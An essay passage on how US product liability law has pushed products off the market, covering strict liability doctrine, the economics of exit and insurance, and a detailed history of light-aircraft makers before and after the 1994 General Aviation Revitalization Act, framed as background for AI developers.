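# When Product Liability Costs Drove Products off the Market, and What This Suggests for AI Developers

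## Product liability and the ways it can remove a product from sale

Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to pay for harm that a defective product causes. In the United States it is mostly state law, and injured people enforce it by suing. The payments compensate the injured, and the prospect of paying gives firms a reason to build safer products. It can also give them a reason to stop selling a product, which economists call market exit.

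People attribute the loss of very different products to injury lawsuits. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, blames them for vaccine companies closing or leaving the US market. Supporters of such lawsuits credit them with helping to end the use of asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes fatal lung disease. If both accounts are right, liability has helped remove both life-saving and deadly products from sale. Engineers also disagree about how much liability matters. In his preface to Hunziker and Jones (1994), *Product Liability and Innovation*, Robert White of the National Academy of Engineering described two camps. One cited record research spending as proof that liability did no damage, while the other had seen complete product lines disappear and attributed this mainly to the cost of lawsuits.

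The dispute now matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI systems as products because these systems can cause harm on a massive scale. To the extent that courts agree, the history of liability for aircraft, vaccines and implants is evidence about what AI companies might do.

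### What an injured person has to prove

The older basis for a claim is negligence, under which a maker is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Through the nineteenth century, most injured users could not sue a maker even for negligence, because courts heard such claims only from people who had a contract with the maker. Sharkey traces the change to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case in which the court let a driver sue the maker of his defective car even though he had bought it from a dealer. Negligence was still hard to prove, because the plaintiff (the person suing) had to show what had gone wrong inside someone else's factory.

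Strict liability removed that burden. The leading case is *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). In 1957 William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined power saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when a piece of wood flew out of it and struck him on the forehead. His experts testified that the screws holding the machine together were inadequate. A jury awarded him $65,000, and the maker appealed, partly on the ground that he had waited too long to complain of a broken warranty. Justice Roger Traynor held for the Supreme Court of California that Greenman did not need a warranty. A manufacturer is strictly liable when it sells an article knowing that nobody will inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Traynor wrote that the purpose was to put the cost of injuries on manufacturers rather than on people "powerless to protect themselves". The jury could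 also reasonably have found the maker careless, so the case did not clearly involve a blameless defendant.

Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and professors, wrote a similar rule into its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The Restatement summarizes state law, and many courts follow it although it binds none of them. Its Section 402A makes a commercial seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care and never dealt with the user. The vast majority of states have adopted this rule, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a law-school text.

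From the beginning, the rule had a significant exception for products that nobody knows how to make safe. The exception appears in an official comment, reproduced in LSU's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (2002). Its main example is the rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but prevented a dreadful death. Under the comment, such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. People injured by a vaccine can still sue over its preparation or warning, so the exception limits the maker's liability but does not eliminate it.

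Everything therefore depends on the word "defective". The Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third)* sorts defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. Sharkey's example is a soda bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass.
- A design defect lies in the plan itself: a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable danger, and its omission leaves the product not reasonably safe.
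- A warning defect, the basis of a failure-to-warn claim, is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

Manufacturing, design and warning claims differ a good deal in how much they threaten a product. A manufacturing claim over a cracked bottle concerns only that bottle. A successful design claim applies to every unit, and the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), a guide for US legislators, notes that the maker may then have to modify the whole line or take it off the market. Rewriting a warning may cost little, but juries can differ on whether it is adequate. In one case in the guide, a family put a smoke detector in a spot that smoke reaches poorly and died in a fire two days later. The maker's pamphlet mentioned the danger in small type among many other warnings, but the court held that a jury could still find the warning inadequate.

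Strict liability is less strict than its name suggests. Courts truly apply it to manufacturing defects, but most now judge designs by weighing risks against usefulness, and warnings by asking what was reasonable. Both tests are close to negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service, many courts use them while still saying that they apply strict liability. Ball's essay originally described design defects as a matter of liability without fault, which a February 2025 note corrects for the period since 1998. Several of the best-known market exits came earlier, in the 1970s and 1980s, when the law was less settled and manufacturers had more reason to fear the stricter reading.

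### Damages, fees and mass torts

A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover medical bills, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, estimate that about half of the money in tort awards is for non-financial losses. Courts can add punitive damages if the defendant behaved outrageously, though many states cap them or require stronger proof. Punitive awards are rare but hard to predict. In *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, a study of the drug industry for the research institute RAND, Steven Garber (2013) lists the vague standards for granting them among the features of the system that push companies towards bad decisions.

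Most plaintiffs pay their lawyers a contingency fee, which is a share of the winnings and nothing if they lose. Polinsky and Shavell report typical fees of 25 to 33 percent for individual plaintiffs and about 18 percent in class actions. This lets people sue who couldn't afford to pay by the hour, but it is also part of the reason victims receive so little of what defendants pay. Polinsky and Shavell report that victims receive about 46 cents of each dollar across the tort system, and 37 to 42 cents in asbestos cases. At 46 cents, defendants pay about $2.17 for each dollar a victim receives.

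The number of claims matters as much as the size of awards. A class action settles the claims of everyone in a defined group in one suit, and a settlement over diet drugs in 2000 covered about six million users. A mass tort consists of thousands of similar injury claims about one product or substance, each with its own plaintiff. Federal courts often send such claims to a single judge for the stages before trial, a procedure called multidistrict litigation. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 68,914 claims pending on 3 August 2026 over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, 23,321 over one group of hernia meshes and 15,246 over firefighting foam. For comparison, Polinsky and Shavell estimate that Americans filed about 79,000 product liability cases of every kind, in state and federal courts, in all of 2006.

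Product liability pressure falls very unevenly. In 1988 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that federal product liability filings had grown 272 percent since 1976. Excluding asbestos, the Dalkon Shield (a contraceptive device) and Bendectin (a drug for morning sickness), they had still grown 104 percent. National totals are a poor guide to what any one maker faced. Makers of durable or slow-acting products also face what insurers call the long tail, in which claims keep arriving for years or decades after the sale, over units the company can no longer change or reprice.

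### What "driven off the market" can mean

People use the phrase for at least five outcomes, and they have different consequences for the buyer.

The simplest way is voluntary withdrawal, in which a maker stops selling a product it could still legally sell. Buyers may hardly notice if other makers continue. If only one or two remain, or supply is under threat, the result is a near-exit, meaning the product is still on sale but one factory closure could make it unavailable.

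Some makers keep selling the product but charge more. Polinsky and Shavell point out that firms must raise prices to cover legal costs as well as compensation, and that the higher prices turn away buyers for whom the product was worth having. Sales can fall far without any announcement, and a maker that later discontinues the product may truthfully cite weak demand.

A bankrupt company may keep selling its products. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company can continue operating while a court works out what it owes, including to people with injury claims. Its shareholders may lose everything while its factories keep shipping products. The number of bankrupt defendants is therefore a poor measure of how many products were removed from sale.

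A supplier can halt a product by refusing to sell a material or component it needs, even if the product's maker wants to continue and has done nothing wrong. The supplier may earn very little from a customer whose products attract very large suits. Section 402A left open whether its rule applied to sellers of components, as the caveat in LSU's *Products Liability* shows. Courts have since answered that question, and Sharkey cites a ruling by California's highest court that the policies behind strict liability apply equally to component makers.

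The last outcome is a regulator's ban, which leaves the maker no choice. In practice, a ban can be hard to distinguish from a withdrawal. The Dalkon Shield left the US market in 1974 after the Food and Drug Administration asked its maker, A.H. Robins, to remove it. The withdrawal was legally voluntary, since the agency had no power to ban a medical device at the time, as the libertarian Cato Institute points out. But the request came amid press reports about a growing number of lawsuits, and the effects of the two can't be separated exactly.

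Products that never reach the shops are even harder to count. In a 1988 Conference Board survey of 500 chief executives, summarised by the free-market Mackinac Center, a third of the firms said they had cancelled a new product because of liability. That figure relies on reports from executives with an interest in changing the law, and nobody can inspect the cancelled products.

### Three questions to ask of every case

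A product that disappeared after a wave of lawsuits might have left the market anyway, since demand may have been falling already or a better substitute may have arrived. Tarry and Truitt (1995), in *Rhetoric and Reality*, were answering two authors who had said that lawsuits "decimated" the makers of small aircraft in the 1980s. Without denying that the suits hurt, they objected that the makers' lobbying had turned a single cause into conventional wisdom, and that anyone who began from it would overlook interest rates and the rest of the economy. A decline that started before the suits needs another explanation, and so does a similar decline among makers whom nobody sued. A large volume of litigation is not enough to show that liability removed a product. Garber's 2013 study found that almost all the plausible cases of drugs disappearing or becoming more expensive because of liability came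 before 1990, yet mass torts with thousands or tens of thousands of claimants continued through the 1990s and 2000s.

Liability works as its defenders intend when it removes a harmful product from sale, but removing a useful one leaves people worse off, sometimes including the people the law was meant to protect. Both kinds of withdrawal can occur in a single industry. Jury verdicts are weak evidence of whether a product was worth keeping because each concerns one injury. Medical research, accident records and what people used instead are better evidence. Garber's earlier study for RAND, *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices* (1993), found that liability had led companies to withdraw products that doctors generally believed were beneficial, and had also encouraged them to invest in safer designs for medical devices. Twenty years later he concluded that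 nobody could determine whether the social benefits of drug liability exceeded its costs.

If lawsuits were the main reason makers left, legal reform should bring them back, or at least stop more from leaving. Tarry and Truitt warned against reading too much into whether an industry recovers after reform. A recovery may be due more to a better economy than to the reform. If the industry stays small, that does not prove the reform was useless, since other problems may be holding it back. And a company that has sold its tools and lost its engineers may not return just because its original reason for leaving is gone.

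### Four kinds of legal relief

We can ask the third question because Congress has mostly changed the law one product at a time. President Clinton vetoed a general product liability bill in 1996, but narrower statutes passed, and these changed particular industries' exposure to liability on specific dates.

A statute of repose ends a maker's liability a fixed number of years after sale, even for injuries that have not yet happened. The 1994 law for small aircraft set the limit at 18 years. No-fault compensation pays injured people from a fund without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault, and Congress set up such a system for childhood vaccines in 1986. Under pre-emption, federal law overrides state law, including state injury claims. The Supreme Court has applied it to some suits over cigarette warnings and medical devices. Supplier protection shields firms that sell materials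 or parts from claims about the finished product. Congress granted it to suppliers of materials for medical implants in 1998.

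## What economic theory says about liability and market exit

A firm keeps selling a product as long as the revenue from one more unit covers its cost, including liability. Let p be the price of a unit, c the cost of making it, and L the liability the firm expects over the unit's lifetime, including legal fees. The firm stops selling when p < c + L.

A rise in L alone does not remove a product from the market, because the firm can try to raise p. Polinsky and Shavell consider a widget that costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average. If lawsuits cost nothing to run, the maker would charge $11. If they instead cost the maker and the buyer $0.40 each per widget, the maker must charge $11.40, and a buyer who allows for her own legal costs is paying $11.80. Someone who values the widget at $11.50 won't buy it, even though it is worth $0.50 more to her than the combined cost of its production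 and harm. If most buyers decide the same way, the maker withdraws the widget. Whether a product leaves the market therefore depends on how much people want it and what else they could buy, as well as on the courts.

### Units the firm has already sold

L covers only the next unit. Claims over older units will arrive even if the firm stops production. Economists call the cost of these claims sunk, and a firm deciding whether to continue should ignore it.

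Ordinary accounting can hide this. Tarry and Truitt give the example of a manufacturer that has 100,000 aircraft in service, builds 200 this year and pays $20 million for liability insurance. Dividing the premium by the year's output gives $100,000 per new aircraft, and they report that the big American makers calculated their published figures this way. But nearly all of the premium covers aircraft built in earlier years. Spread over all 100,200 aircraft, it comes to about $200 each for the year. If a new aircraft flies for 30 years at that rate, its liability cost is about $6,000 before discounting. New aircraft may attract more claims than old ones, but even at five times the average rate the figure would be $30,000.

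The $100,000 can also change without any change in the law. It falls to $50,000 if the maker builds 400 aircraft and rises to $200,000 if it builds 100. A slump caused by high interest rates would sharply raise the liability cost per aircraft, and a maker that added the whole amount to its price would deepen the slump. So when liability cost per aircraft rises while sales fall, that is poor evidence that liability caused the fall in sales.

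### How old claims can still stop production

The sunk-cost argument assumes that a firm can pay its old claims and still raise money. Suppose a company has $30 million of assets and faces $50 million of old claims. A new production line would cost $10 million and return $15 million, so it is worth building. But the company would then have $45 million against $50 million of claims. The claimants would take all of it, so investors would not put up the $10 million unless they could arrange to be repaid before the claimants.

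Insurance terms can have the same effect. A maker has to renew its cover every year for as long as its old units are in use, and an insurer could refuse to renew unless the maker dropped the product. Dropping it would then reduce the cost of liability for units already sold, so that cost would no longer be sunk.

In bankruptcy, a line that covers c + L is worth more to the claimants if it keeps running than if it closes, so they have a reason to keep it going or sell it. The company can also sell the line's designs and tools to a buyer that doesn't take on the old claims, and the product then stays on sale under another owner. If courts would hold the buyer liable for units the seller already sold, such a sale is much harder to arrange, and the tail may still cause the line to close.

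A new company has no old units and pays only c + L. If established makers leave because of the tail, newcomers should take over their customers, but if L itself is too high, nobody should want to enter. Entry by new companies is therefore a useful test for the case histories. Tarry and Truitt report, for instance, that sellers of kit aircraft moved into the single-engine market as the established makers withdrew. The test is imperfect because a new company also tends to have few assets to lose in a lawsuit, so it may enter even when L is too high.

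### Firms that cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. A firm with $30,000 in assets loses no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. Its expected liability is therefore smaller than the harm it expects to cause, so it may stay in a business it ought to leave. His example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

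Such a firm may also take too little care, and this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Suppose a $5,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 percent to 4 percent. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents $6,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm with $60,000 in assets saves only 6 percent of $60,000, or $3,600, by taking the precaution, so it doesn't. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the firm from liability, which saves it 10 percent of $60,000, or $6,000, so it does. A firm with only $30,000 skips the precaution under either rule.

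Insurance could cover the shortfall, but these firms have little reason to buy it. If the firm with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70% of its premium would pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

Liability weighs most on the firms best able to pay, so they may be the first to leave the market. Their customers can end up buying from smaller makers that have less reason to be careful. Some firms also deliberately keep few assets within reach of lawsuits. *Death of Liability* compares the system to a poker game in which players who keep their chips off the table can still win. Legislators can respond by requiring minimum assets or liability insurance, which Shavell (2005) analyzes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. These rules can improve decisions about risk, but they also keep out some small firms whose activity would be worthwhile.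 Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful if insurers can observe their precautions, but less careful otherwise.

### Why insurers leave

A product can cover its average liability and still be too risky for a company to sell if the worst case would ruin the company. Firms buy insurance against such losses, and insurers can supply it cheaply when the losses are independent of one another. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, it expects to pay $10 million and will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If a single court ruling would trigger all 1,000 claims together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer faces a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion, which few insurers could survive. Product liability carries this danger because a finding against a design applies to every unit. An insurer that cannot estimate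 the probability of such a ruling has no basis for setting a premium.

In 1985 and 1986 American insurers cut back liability cover so sharply that people spoke of an insurance crisis. George Priest, in *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (1987), reports that insurers refused to cover some nurse-midwives, day-care centres and local governments at any price. Cover for Hartford, Connecticut, fell from $31 million to $4 million. Parks removed playground equipment and city schools removed diving boards. Insurers also replaced policies that covered any injury during the policy year with policies that covered only claims filed during that year, which left manufacturers once again bearing the risk of claims filed years after an injury.

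Priest, a law professor at Yale, thought insurers left the market because of adverse selection, in which low-risk customers drop out of a pool because they are paying for high-risk ones. He did not think more lawsuits or legal uncertainty alone explained the exit, since more lawsuits should make firms want more insurance and insurers could have charged more for it. An insurer that covers drivers directly can charge by age and accident record, but a car maker has to build one average premium into the price every buyer pays. As careful buyers leave, the average risk of the rest rises, and so does the premium. Safer firms likewise leave the insurers' pools and insure themselves, until no group is similar enough in risk to cover.

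Others put more weight on the legal climate and interest rates. *The Causes of the Insurance Crisis* finds none of four common explanations sufficient, but treats the risk of insuring businesses under the law of the time as the main long-term cause. According to *The Dimensions of the Product Liability Crisis*, litigation had been escalating for years, and rising interest rates in the early 1980s partly hid this. Insurers invest premiums until they have to pay claims, so high rates let them charge less. This account seems to explain the timing better than Priest's, since careful and careless drivers had already been paying the same price for cars for decades.

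Many firms that lost their insurance kept selling their products by setting aside their own money or forming mutual insurance groups, although Priest thought this only postponed the cost. He also cites another Conference Board survey, from 1987, in which a quarter of the 500 largest American corporations said they had withdrawn products or services because of liability.

### When exit is a good outcome

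Exit is efficient when a product does more harm than good, counting everyone it affects. Suppose a widget costs $10 to make and causes $8 of harm on average, and no buyer values it above $15. Its full cost is $18, so it should not be sold. Without liability, it could sell for $10. Buyers who know the risk would refuse it at that price, but buyers who think the harm is only $2 would buy it if they valued it above $12. Liability would raise the price to at least $18, at which nobody would buy it, and the maker would leave the market.

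Liability can also remove products that were worth keeping. One reason is that a maker pays for the harm its product does but can charge only for the benefit to the buyer. For example, a vaccine dose might cost $10 to make and carry $4 of expected liability. The patient values it at $12, and other people gain $20 because the patient won't infect them. Each dose is worth $32 in total and costs $14, but no patient will pay $14 for it, so the maker stops selling it.

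Courts can also blame a product for illnesses it did not cause. Suppose a million people use a harmless product, and 1 percent of them later develop a common disease, as they would have without it. If 500 of those 10,000 people sue and collect $200,000 each, the maker pays $100 million, or $100 per user. This liability grows with the number of users, so a popular harmless product can be in more danger than a harmful one that few people buy.

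Legal costs do damage even when courts make no mistakes, because a maker that wins every case still pays its lawyers. Polinsky and Shavell calculated how badly buyers must misjudge a danger for liability to improve their buying decisions. Let H be the average harm, and suppose buyers underestimate it by a fraction λ. Without liability, they act as if the product were λH cheaper than it really is. With liability, if legal costs equal the money that victims keep, buyers act as if the product were (2 − λ)H/3 more expensive than it really is. The two errors are equal when λ is one half. Liability therefore helps only if buyers underestimate the danger by more than half or believe it is more than double its true size. The calculation covers only buying decisions, not any effect on product safety.

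### Why liability can raise or lower innovation

A firm replaces an old product when the new one would earn more after development costs. Galasso and Luo (2024) use this rule in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* to show that lawsuits could make replacement more or less likely. Suppose an old device earns $10 million a year and a safer successor would earn $9 million, so the firm keeps the old one. If lawsuits start to cost the old device $3 million a year, it earns only $7 million and the firm switches. Publicity about the lawsuits may also make customers willing to pay more for safety. But if the firm expects lawsuits to cost the successor $4 million a year, the successor would earn only $5 million, and the firm keeps the old device.

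Courts may treat new products more harshly than old ones. Galasso and Luo describe an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* warns that such a bias would discourage products that reduce danger overall but introduce an unfamiliar risk. Improving a product during a lawsuit can also hurt the maker, because plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Lawyers therefore advise caution about redesign at the time when it might prevent the most injuries.

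### The case against product liability, and the replies

Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability for widely sold products often costs more than it is worth, even if courts apply the law correctly. They accept that it can improve safety and compensate victims, but think it adds little because dangerous products already lose customers, regulators already set standards, and about 85 percent of Americans had health insurance when they wrote. They cite studies of light aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no measurable gain in safety from the growth of litigation, and weigh the small benefits against the system's heavy legal costs. They regard liability as more useful for products that sell in small numbers, which neither the press nor regulators watch closely. The case for liability is also stronger when a company harms people who aren't its customers, such as fishermen after an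 oil spill, because they cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere.

*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) models how liability interacts with safety regulation. In the model, a drug maker facing lawsuits adds safety until a further improvement would cost more than the liability it saves. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires more safety than that, the maker meets the requirement with or without lawsuits, and liability only raises the price. If the agency requires less, removing liability lowers both price and safety, and patients may gain or lose overall.

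Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, object that Polinsky and Shavell put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The few existing studies use crude measures, so their failure to detect a safety benefit is a weak reason to abolish a body of law. Without that law, a woman burned when her toaster caught fire would get nothing from its maker, even if she could prove that the company had unreasonably neglected the risk. Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that Polinsky and Shavell examined courts more severely than markets and regulators. Buyers often learn about a defect only after it has injured people, and agencies are short of money and depend on companies for information. Lawsuits help with both problems by uncovering documents and attracting the attention of reporters and officials, so markets and regulators might work less well without them.

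Their objection to the choice of products matters most for the history of market exits. Aircraft need much of the same engineering to fly at all as to avoid crashing, so their makers would work hard on safety even without lawsuits. Vaccine makers have few alternative designs. Polinsky and Shavell themselves allow that market forces and regulation may be stronger in these industries than for the average widely sold product. Makers in these two industries were also among those that most famously blamed liability for leaving the market, and lawsuits probably had less room to improve safety there than elsewhere. The argument against liability is much less persuasive for a product whose buyers cannot judge the danger and whose regulator is weak or absent.

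## Light aircraft in the United States since 1978

Light aircraft are part of general aviation, which covers all civil flying outside the scheduled airlines, from business jets to the small propeller aircraft in which most people learn to fly. American makers shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to Stolzer's *The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* (1998). Sales of aircraft with piston engines, which work like a car's, fell the most, from about 14,000 a year to 555, according to Rodriguez's *Tort Reform & GARA*.

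Cessna, Piper and Beech had dominated this market. Cessna, the largest, stopped making piston aircraft in 1986 but went on making business jets. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001) reports that Beech had closed most of its single-engine lines by the end of that year. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991, when it had 45 workers, down from a peak of 15,000. It also struggled to supply parts for the more than 70,000 Pipers still flying, so its collapse also hurt existing owners.

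### The manufacturers' case

Russell Meyer, the head of Cessna, said in 1994 that unlimited exposure to litigation was the "sole reason" his company had closed its single-engine lines and kept them closed. A light aircraft can fly for decades, and no federal law then limited how long after its sale an injured person could sue the maker. Rodriguez, a law student and pilot, reports that Cessna spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits in the eight years after it stopped production, about as much as it had once spent on research. At least one of the suits concerned a 47-year-old aircraft.

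Those eight years are also a problem for Meyer's explanation, because closing the production lines could avoid liability only for aircraft not yet built. The makers' published figures did not show that cost separately.

The best-known figure for the whole industry is a rise in liability costs from $24 million a year to more than $200 million. GAO traces it to a study for the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), which covered claims and defence costs and dated the rise to 1976–86. Rodriguez, following a congressional report, dates it to 1978–92. Stolzer quotes an insurance manager who gives $24 million for 1979 and $200 million for 1993, and describes the sums as premiums. Costs clearly rose a great deal, but because the sources give different dates, these figures don't show whether most of the rise came before or after sales collapsed.

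In 1987 the three big makers said that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft they built. Tarry and Truitt criticised this figure for charging the whole fleet's cost to one year's output. The insurance manager's numbers show the effect of this method. In 1979, $24 million in premiums spread over 14,000 new aircraft came to about $1,700 each. In 1993, $200 million spread over 950 came to about $210,000 each. Premiums rose only about eightfold, but the cost per new aircraft rose more than 120-fold because production also fell to about a fifteenth of its 1979 level.

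The average new single-engine piston aircraft cost just over $25,000 in 1975 and nearly $112,000 in 1990, which GAO calculates as slightly more than a doubling after inflation. The real increase was therefore about $57,000 in 1990 dollars. Buyers cannot have been paying an extra $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft for liability unless other costs had fallen.

Beech studied its own accidents at the request of a House subcommittee and counted 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators had not attributed any of them to a defect in design or manufacture, yet the average claim was about $10 million. Even though Beech won most of the cases, its defence costs and losses averaged $530,000 per accident, or about $108 million in total. This is the makers' strongest evidence, because it suggests that they paid heavily for accidents they did not cause. But the investigators were mainly looking for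 the event that started each crash, and a better-designed aircraft might have survived a crash caused by pilot error.

Engineers complained as much about lost time as about money. *General Aviation Engineering in a Product Liability Environment* (Peterman, 1994) reports that one unnamed company's outside legal costs and losses on a line of engines averaged 51 percent of its engineering spending on that line between 1982 and 1992, ranging from 23 to 116 percent in single years. In some cases, engineers spent 20 percent of their time preparing documents for lawyers. Peterman also reports that some makers removed useful advice from their manuals. For example, they cut instructions on how a pilot without instrument training could get safely out of cloud, because lawyers had argued that such advice encouraged those pilots to fly in bad weather. His percentages come from one product line, and he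 does not say how typical it was.

The makers' supporters also collected lawsuits that sounded absurd. In one, a pilot overloaded a two-seat trainer and crashed into an airport building, and a small boy riding without a seat or belt suffered a brain injury. The pilot defaulted on a $750,000 judgment, and Cessna had to pay $1 million. In most states, a defendant only slightly at fault could have to pay the whole judgment if the other defendants didn't pay. Unison Industries, which made ignition systems, paid $20,000 to settle a case over an aircraft that crashed after taking off with a large bird's nest in its engine's air intake. Unison also spent $10,000 clearing its name over a crash in Hawaii, although its product was not on the aircraft. Cessna and several parts makers faced a $4.5 million claim after a drunk pilot ran out of fuel, and settled for $50,000 after four years.

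Apart from the $1 million judgment, the makers paid little to the injured people in these cases, and their main expense was legal defence. Ed Bolen, who worked for the Senate sponsor of the 1994 reform, recalls in AIN's *Remembering GARA* that makers usually won but spent an average of $500,000 per suit. Some of this expense was their own choice. Tarry and Truitt report that the makers had decided to fight virtually every case, whatever its merits, because they feared that admitting even a small defect would reduce sales.

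### Why buyers disappeared

Tarry and Truitt show that aircraft production fell from nearly 16,000 in 1966 to under 8,000 in 1970, before the makers regarded liability as a serious threat. Production then more than doubled by 1978, while lawsuits were becoming more common. A chart that starts in 1979 omits this history and makes lawsuits look like an obvious cause of the later decline. But the earlier fall had ordinary commercial causes, and the later one could have had them too.

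They argue that the boom of the late 1970s was partly artificial. Inflation was high, and dealers bought aircraft hoping to resell them at a profit. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, also subsidised flying lessons, and veterans hurried to enrol when it seemed Congress might end the subsidy. Flying schools ordered more aircraft to teach them. Neither kind of demand could last, and the boom left a large surplus of nearly new aircraft.

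Economic conditions then worsened for the makers. Fuel prices rose sharply in 1979. The prime rate, which banks charge their most reliable business customers, reached 19 percent in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. Most private buyers need a loan, so makers offered them discounted interest rates and low deposits, which reduced the profit on the aircraft they sold.

John Baker, president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, the main pilots' organisation, took a similar view in 1988. He wrote that liability judgments were only a symptom of the shortage of new aircraft, and blamed "some unbelievable bad business decisions" by the makers 15 to 20 years earlier, along with poor products. If they were selling 20,000 to 25,000 good aircraft a year, he argued, liability insurance would cost little more per aircraft than in the mid-1970s. His organisation later campaigned for the reform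 the makers wanted, and by 1994 it reported that 92 percent of pilots supported it.

GAO adds several other causes. Congress repealed an investment tax credit that had made aircraft cheaper for businesses. Thousands of used aircraft from the 1970s were for sale, and many could fly for 30 years or more. New models offered few important improvements, so a buyer in 1986 had little reason to pay extra for one. Interest in flying was also falling, and the number of student pilots dropped from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994. High aircraft prices may have discouraged some would-be pilots, but GAO's experts also thought people were choosing cheaper and easier hobbies.

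The order of events supports these explanations for the first part of the decline. AIN reports shipments of nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979 and about 2,500 six years later, a drop of about 86 percent before Cessna closed its piston lines. The explanations fit the following years less well. Production had recovered from the 1970 slump within a few years, but it kept falling in the 1980s even though the economy grew for most of the decade and interest rates came down. The surplus of used aircraft accounts for some of this difference, and liability is a plausible cause of the rest.

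The makers also had a more profitable business to move into. While sales of single-engine aircraft collapsed, the total revenue of GAMA's members rose because they were selling more expensive business aircraft. These earned larger profits, so a jet could easily absorb a liability cost that could wipe out the profit on a small trainer. Professional pilots also flew them, which meant fewer accidents and fewer lawsuits. Cessna kept making jets under the same liability law that Meyer blamed for closing its piston lines.

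### The V-tail Bonanza

The makers' list of absurd lawsuits did not mention the Beech Bonanza. Beech introduced this single-engine aircraft in 1947 with two tail surfaces in a V instead of the usual upright fin and horizontal tailplane, and sold more than 10,000 of them. According to Tarry and Truitt, about 250 broke up in flight, killing more than 500 people. Federal investigators found that such break-ups accounted for about a quarter of V-tail accidents, compared with about 1 percent in general aviation as a whole. Beech blamed pilots for flying too fast, but its otherwise identical Bonanza with an ordinary tail broke up less than one-twentieth as often.

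The weakness probably came from a change in the early 1950s, when Beech enlarged the tail by adding six inches of metal to the front of each surface. Beech did not move forward the front spar, the beam that fixes the surface to the body. This left about fifteen inches at the front of the tail with no direct attachment to the aircraft. In 1956 a federal investigator recommended a redesign with the spar further forward. A group of owners asked engineers to design a repair in 1957, and regulators recommended that Beech look into it, but the company made no change. In 1958 Beech compared the V-tail with an ordinary tail, calculated that the ordinary one would cost about $1,047 more per aircraft, and kept the V-tail.

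Beech won every lawsuit over the Bonanza's V-tail until *Beyer v. Beech*. In May 1979 Joseph Beyer, a professional pilot, was delivering a 1956 Bonanza from Florida to Mississippi when it broke up in the air. Beech argued that he had become disoriented and gone into a high-speed dive, a defence that had worked before. But several people on the ground had seen the aircraft break up while it was descending fairly level. The first jury could not agree, but in 1985 a second jury decided within two hours that the tail design was defective. Beech strengthened the tail only after this verdict and another prominent crash, more than 25 years after the first warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now requires a modification and more frequent inspections for the older V-tails.

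Tarry and Truitt take much of this account from an article in *Trial*, a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, so it may be one-sided about Beech. But the comparison between the two tails comes from federal investigators, and the difference is hard to explain by pilot error unless V-tail pilots were far more careless than pilots of the other Bonanza. The case also counts against the argument that lawsuits add little to the safety of popular, closely regulated products, because customers kept buying the aircraft and regulators knew about the weakness for decades without forcing a repair.

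In at least one case, a judge also found that Piper had altered and destroyed evidence. The case, *Carlucci v. Piper* (1984), followed the crash of a Piper turboprop in Ireland that killed four business executives. As punishment, the judge did not allow Piper to defend itself on the merits. Piper agreed to a judgment of $10 million.

### The 1994 Act

Aircraft makers lobbied for reform for most of a decade before Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994. The act is a statute of repose, with an 18-year period starting when an aircraft is first sold. It covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. It also covers engines and other parts, but a replacement part has its own 18-year period, which starts when it is installed.

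The reasoning was that a design defect will come to light within 18 years, particularly when mechanics must inspect every aircraft each year. Nobody derived the number from accident data. Bolen recalls that the sponsors began with 12 years and moved to 15. He says Senator Howard Metzenbaum, an opponent of liability reform, told them he was "coming down from infinity", and they accepted his figure of 18.

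Four kinds of claim can still go ahead after 18 years:

- The maker knowingly misled the FAA or concealed required safety information from it.
- The injured person was a passenger travelling for emergency medical treatment.
- The injured person was not aboard the aircraft.
- The maker gave a written warranty that lasts longer than 18 years.

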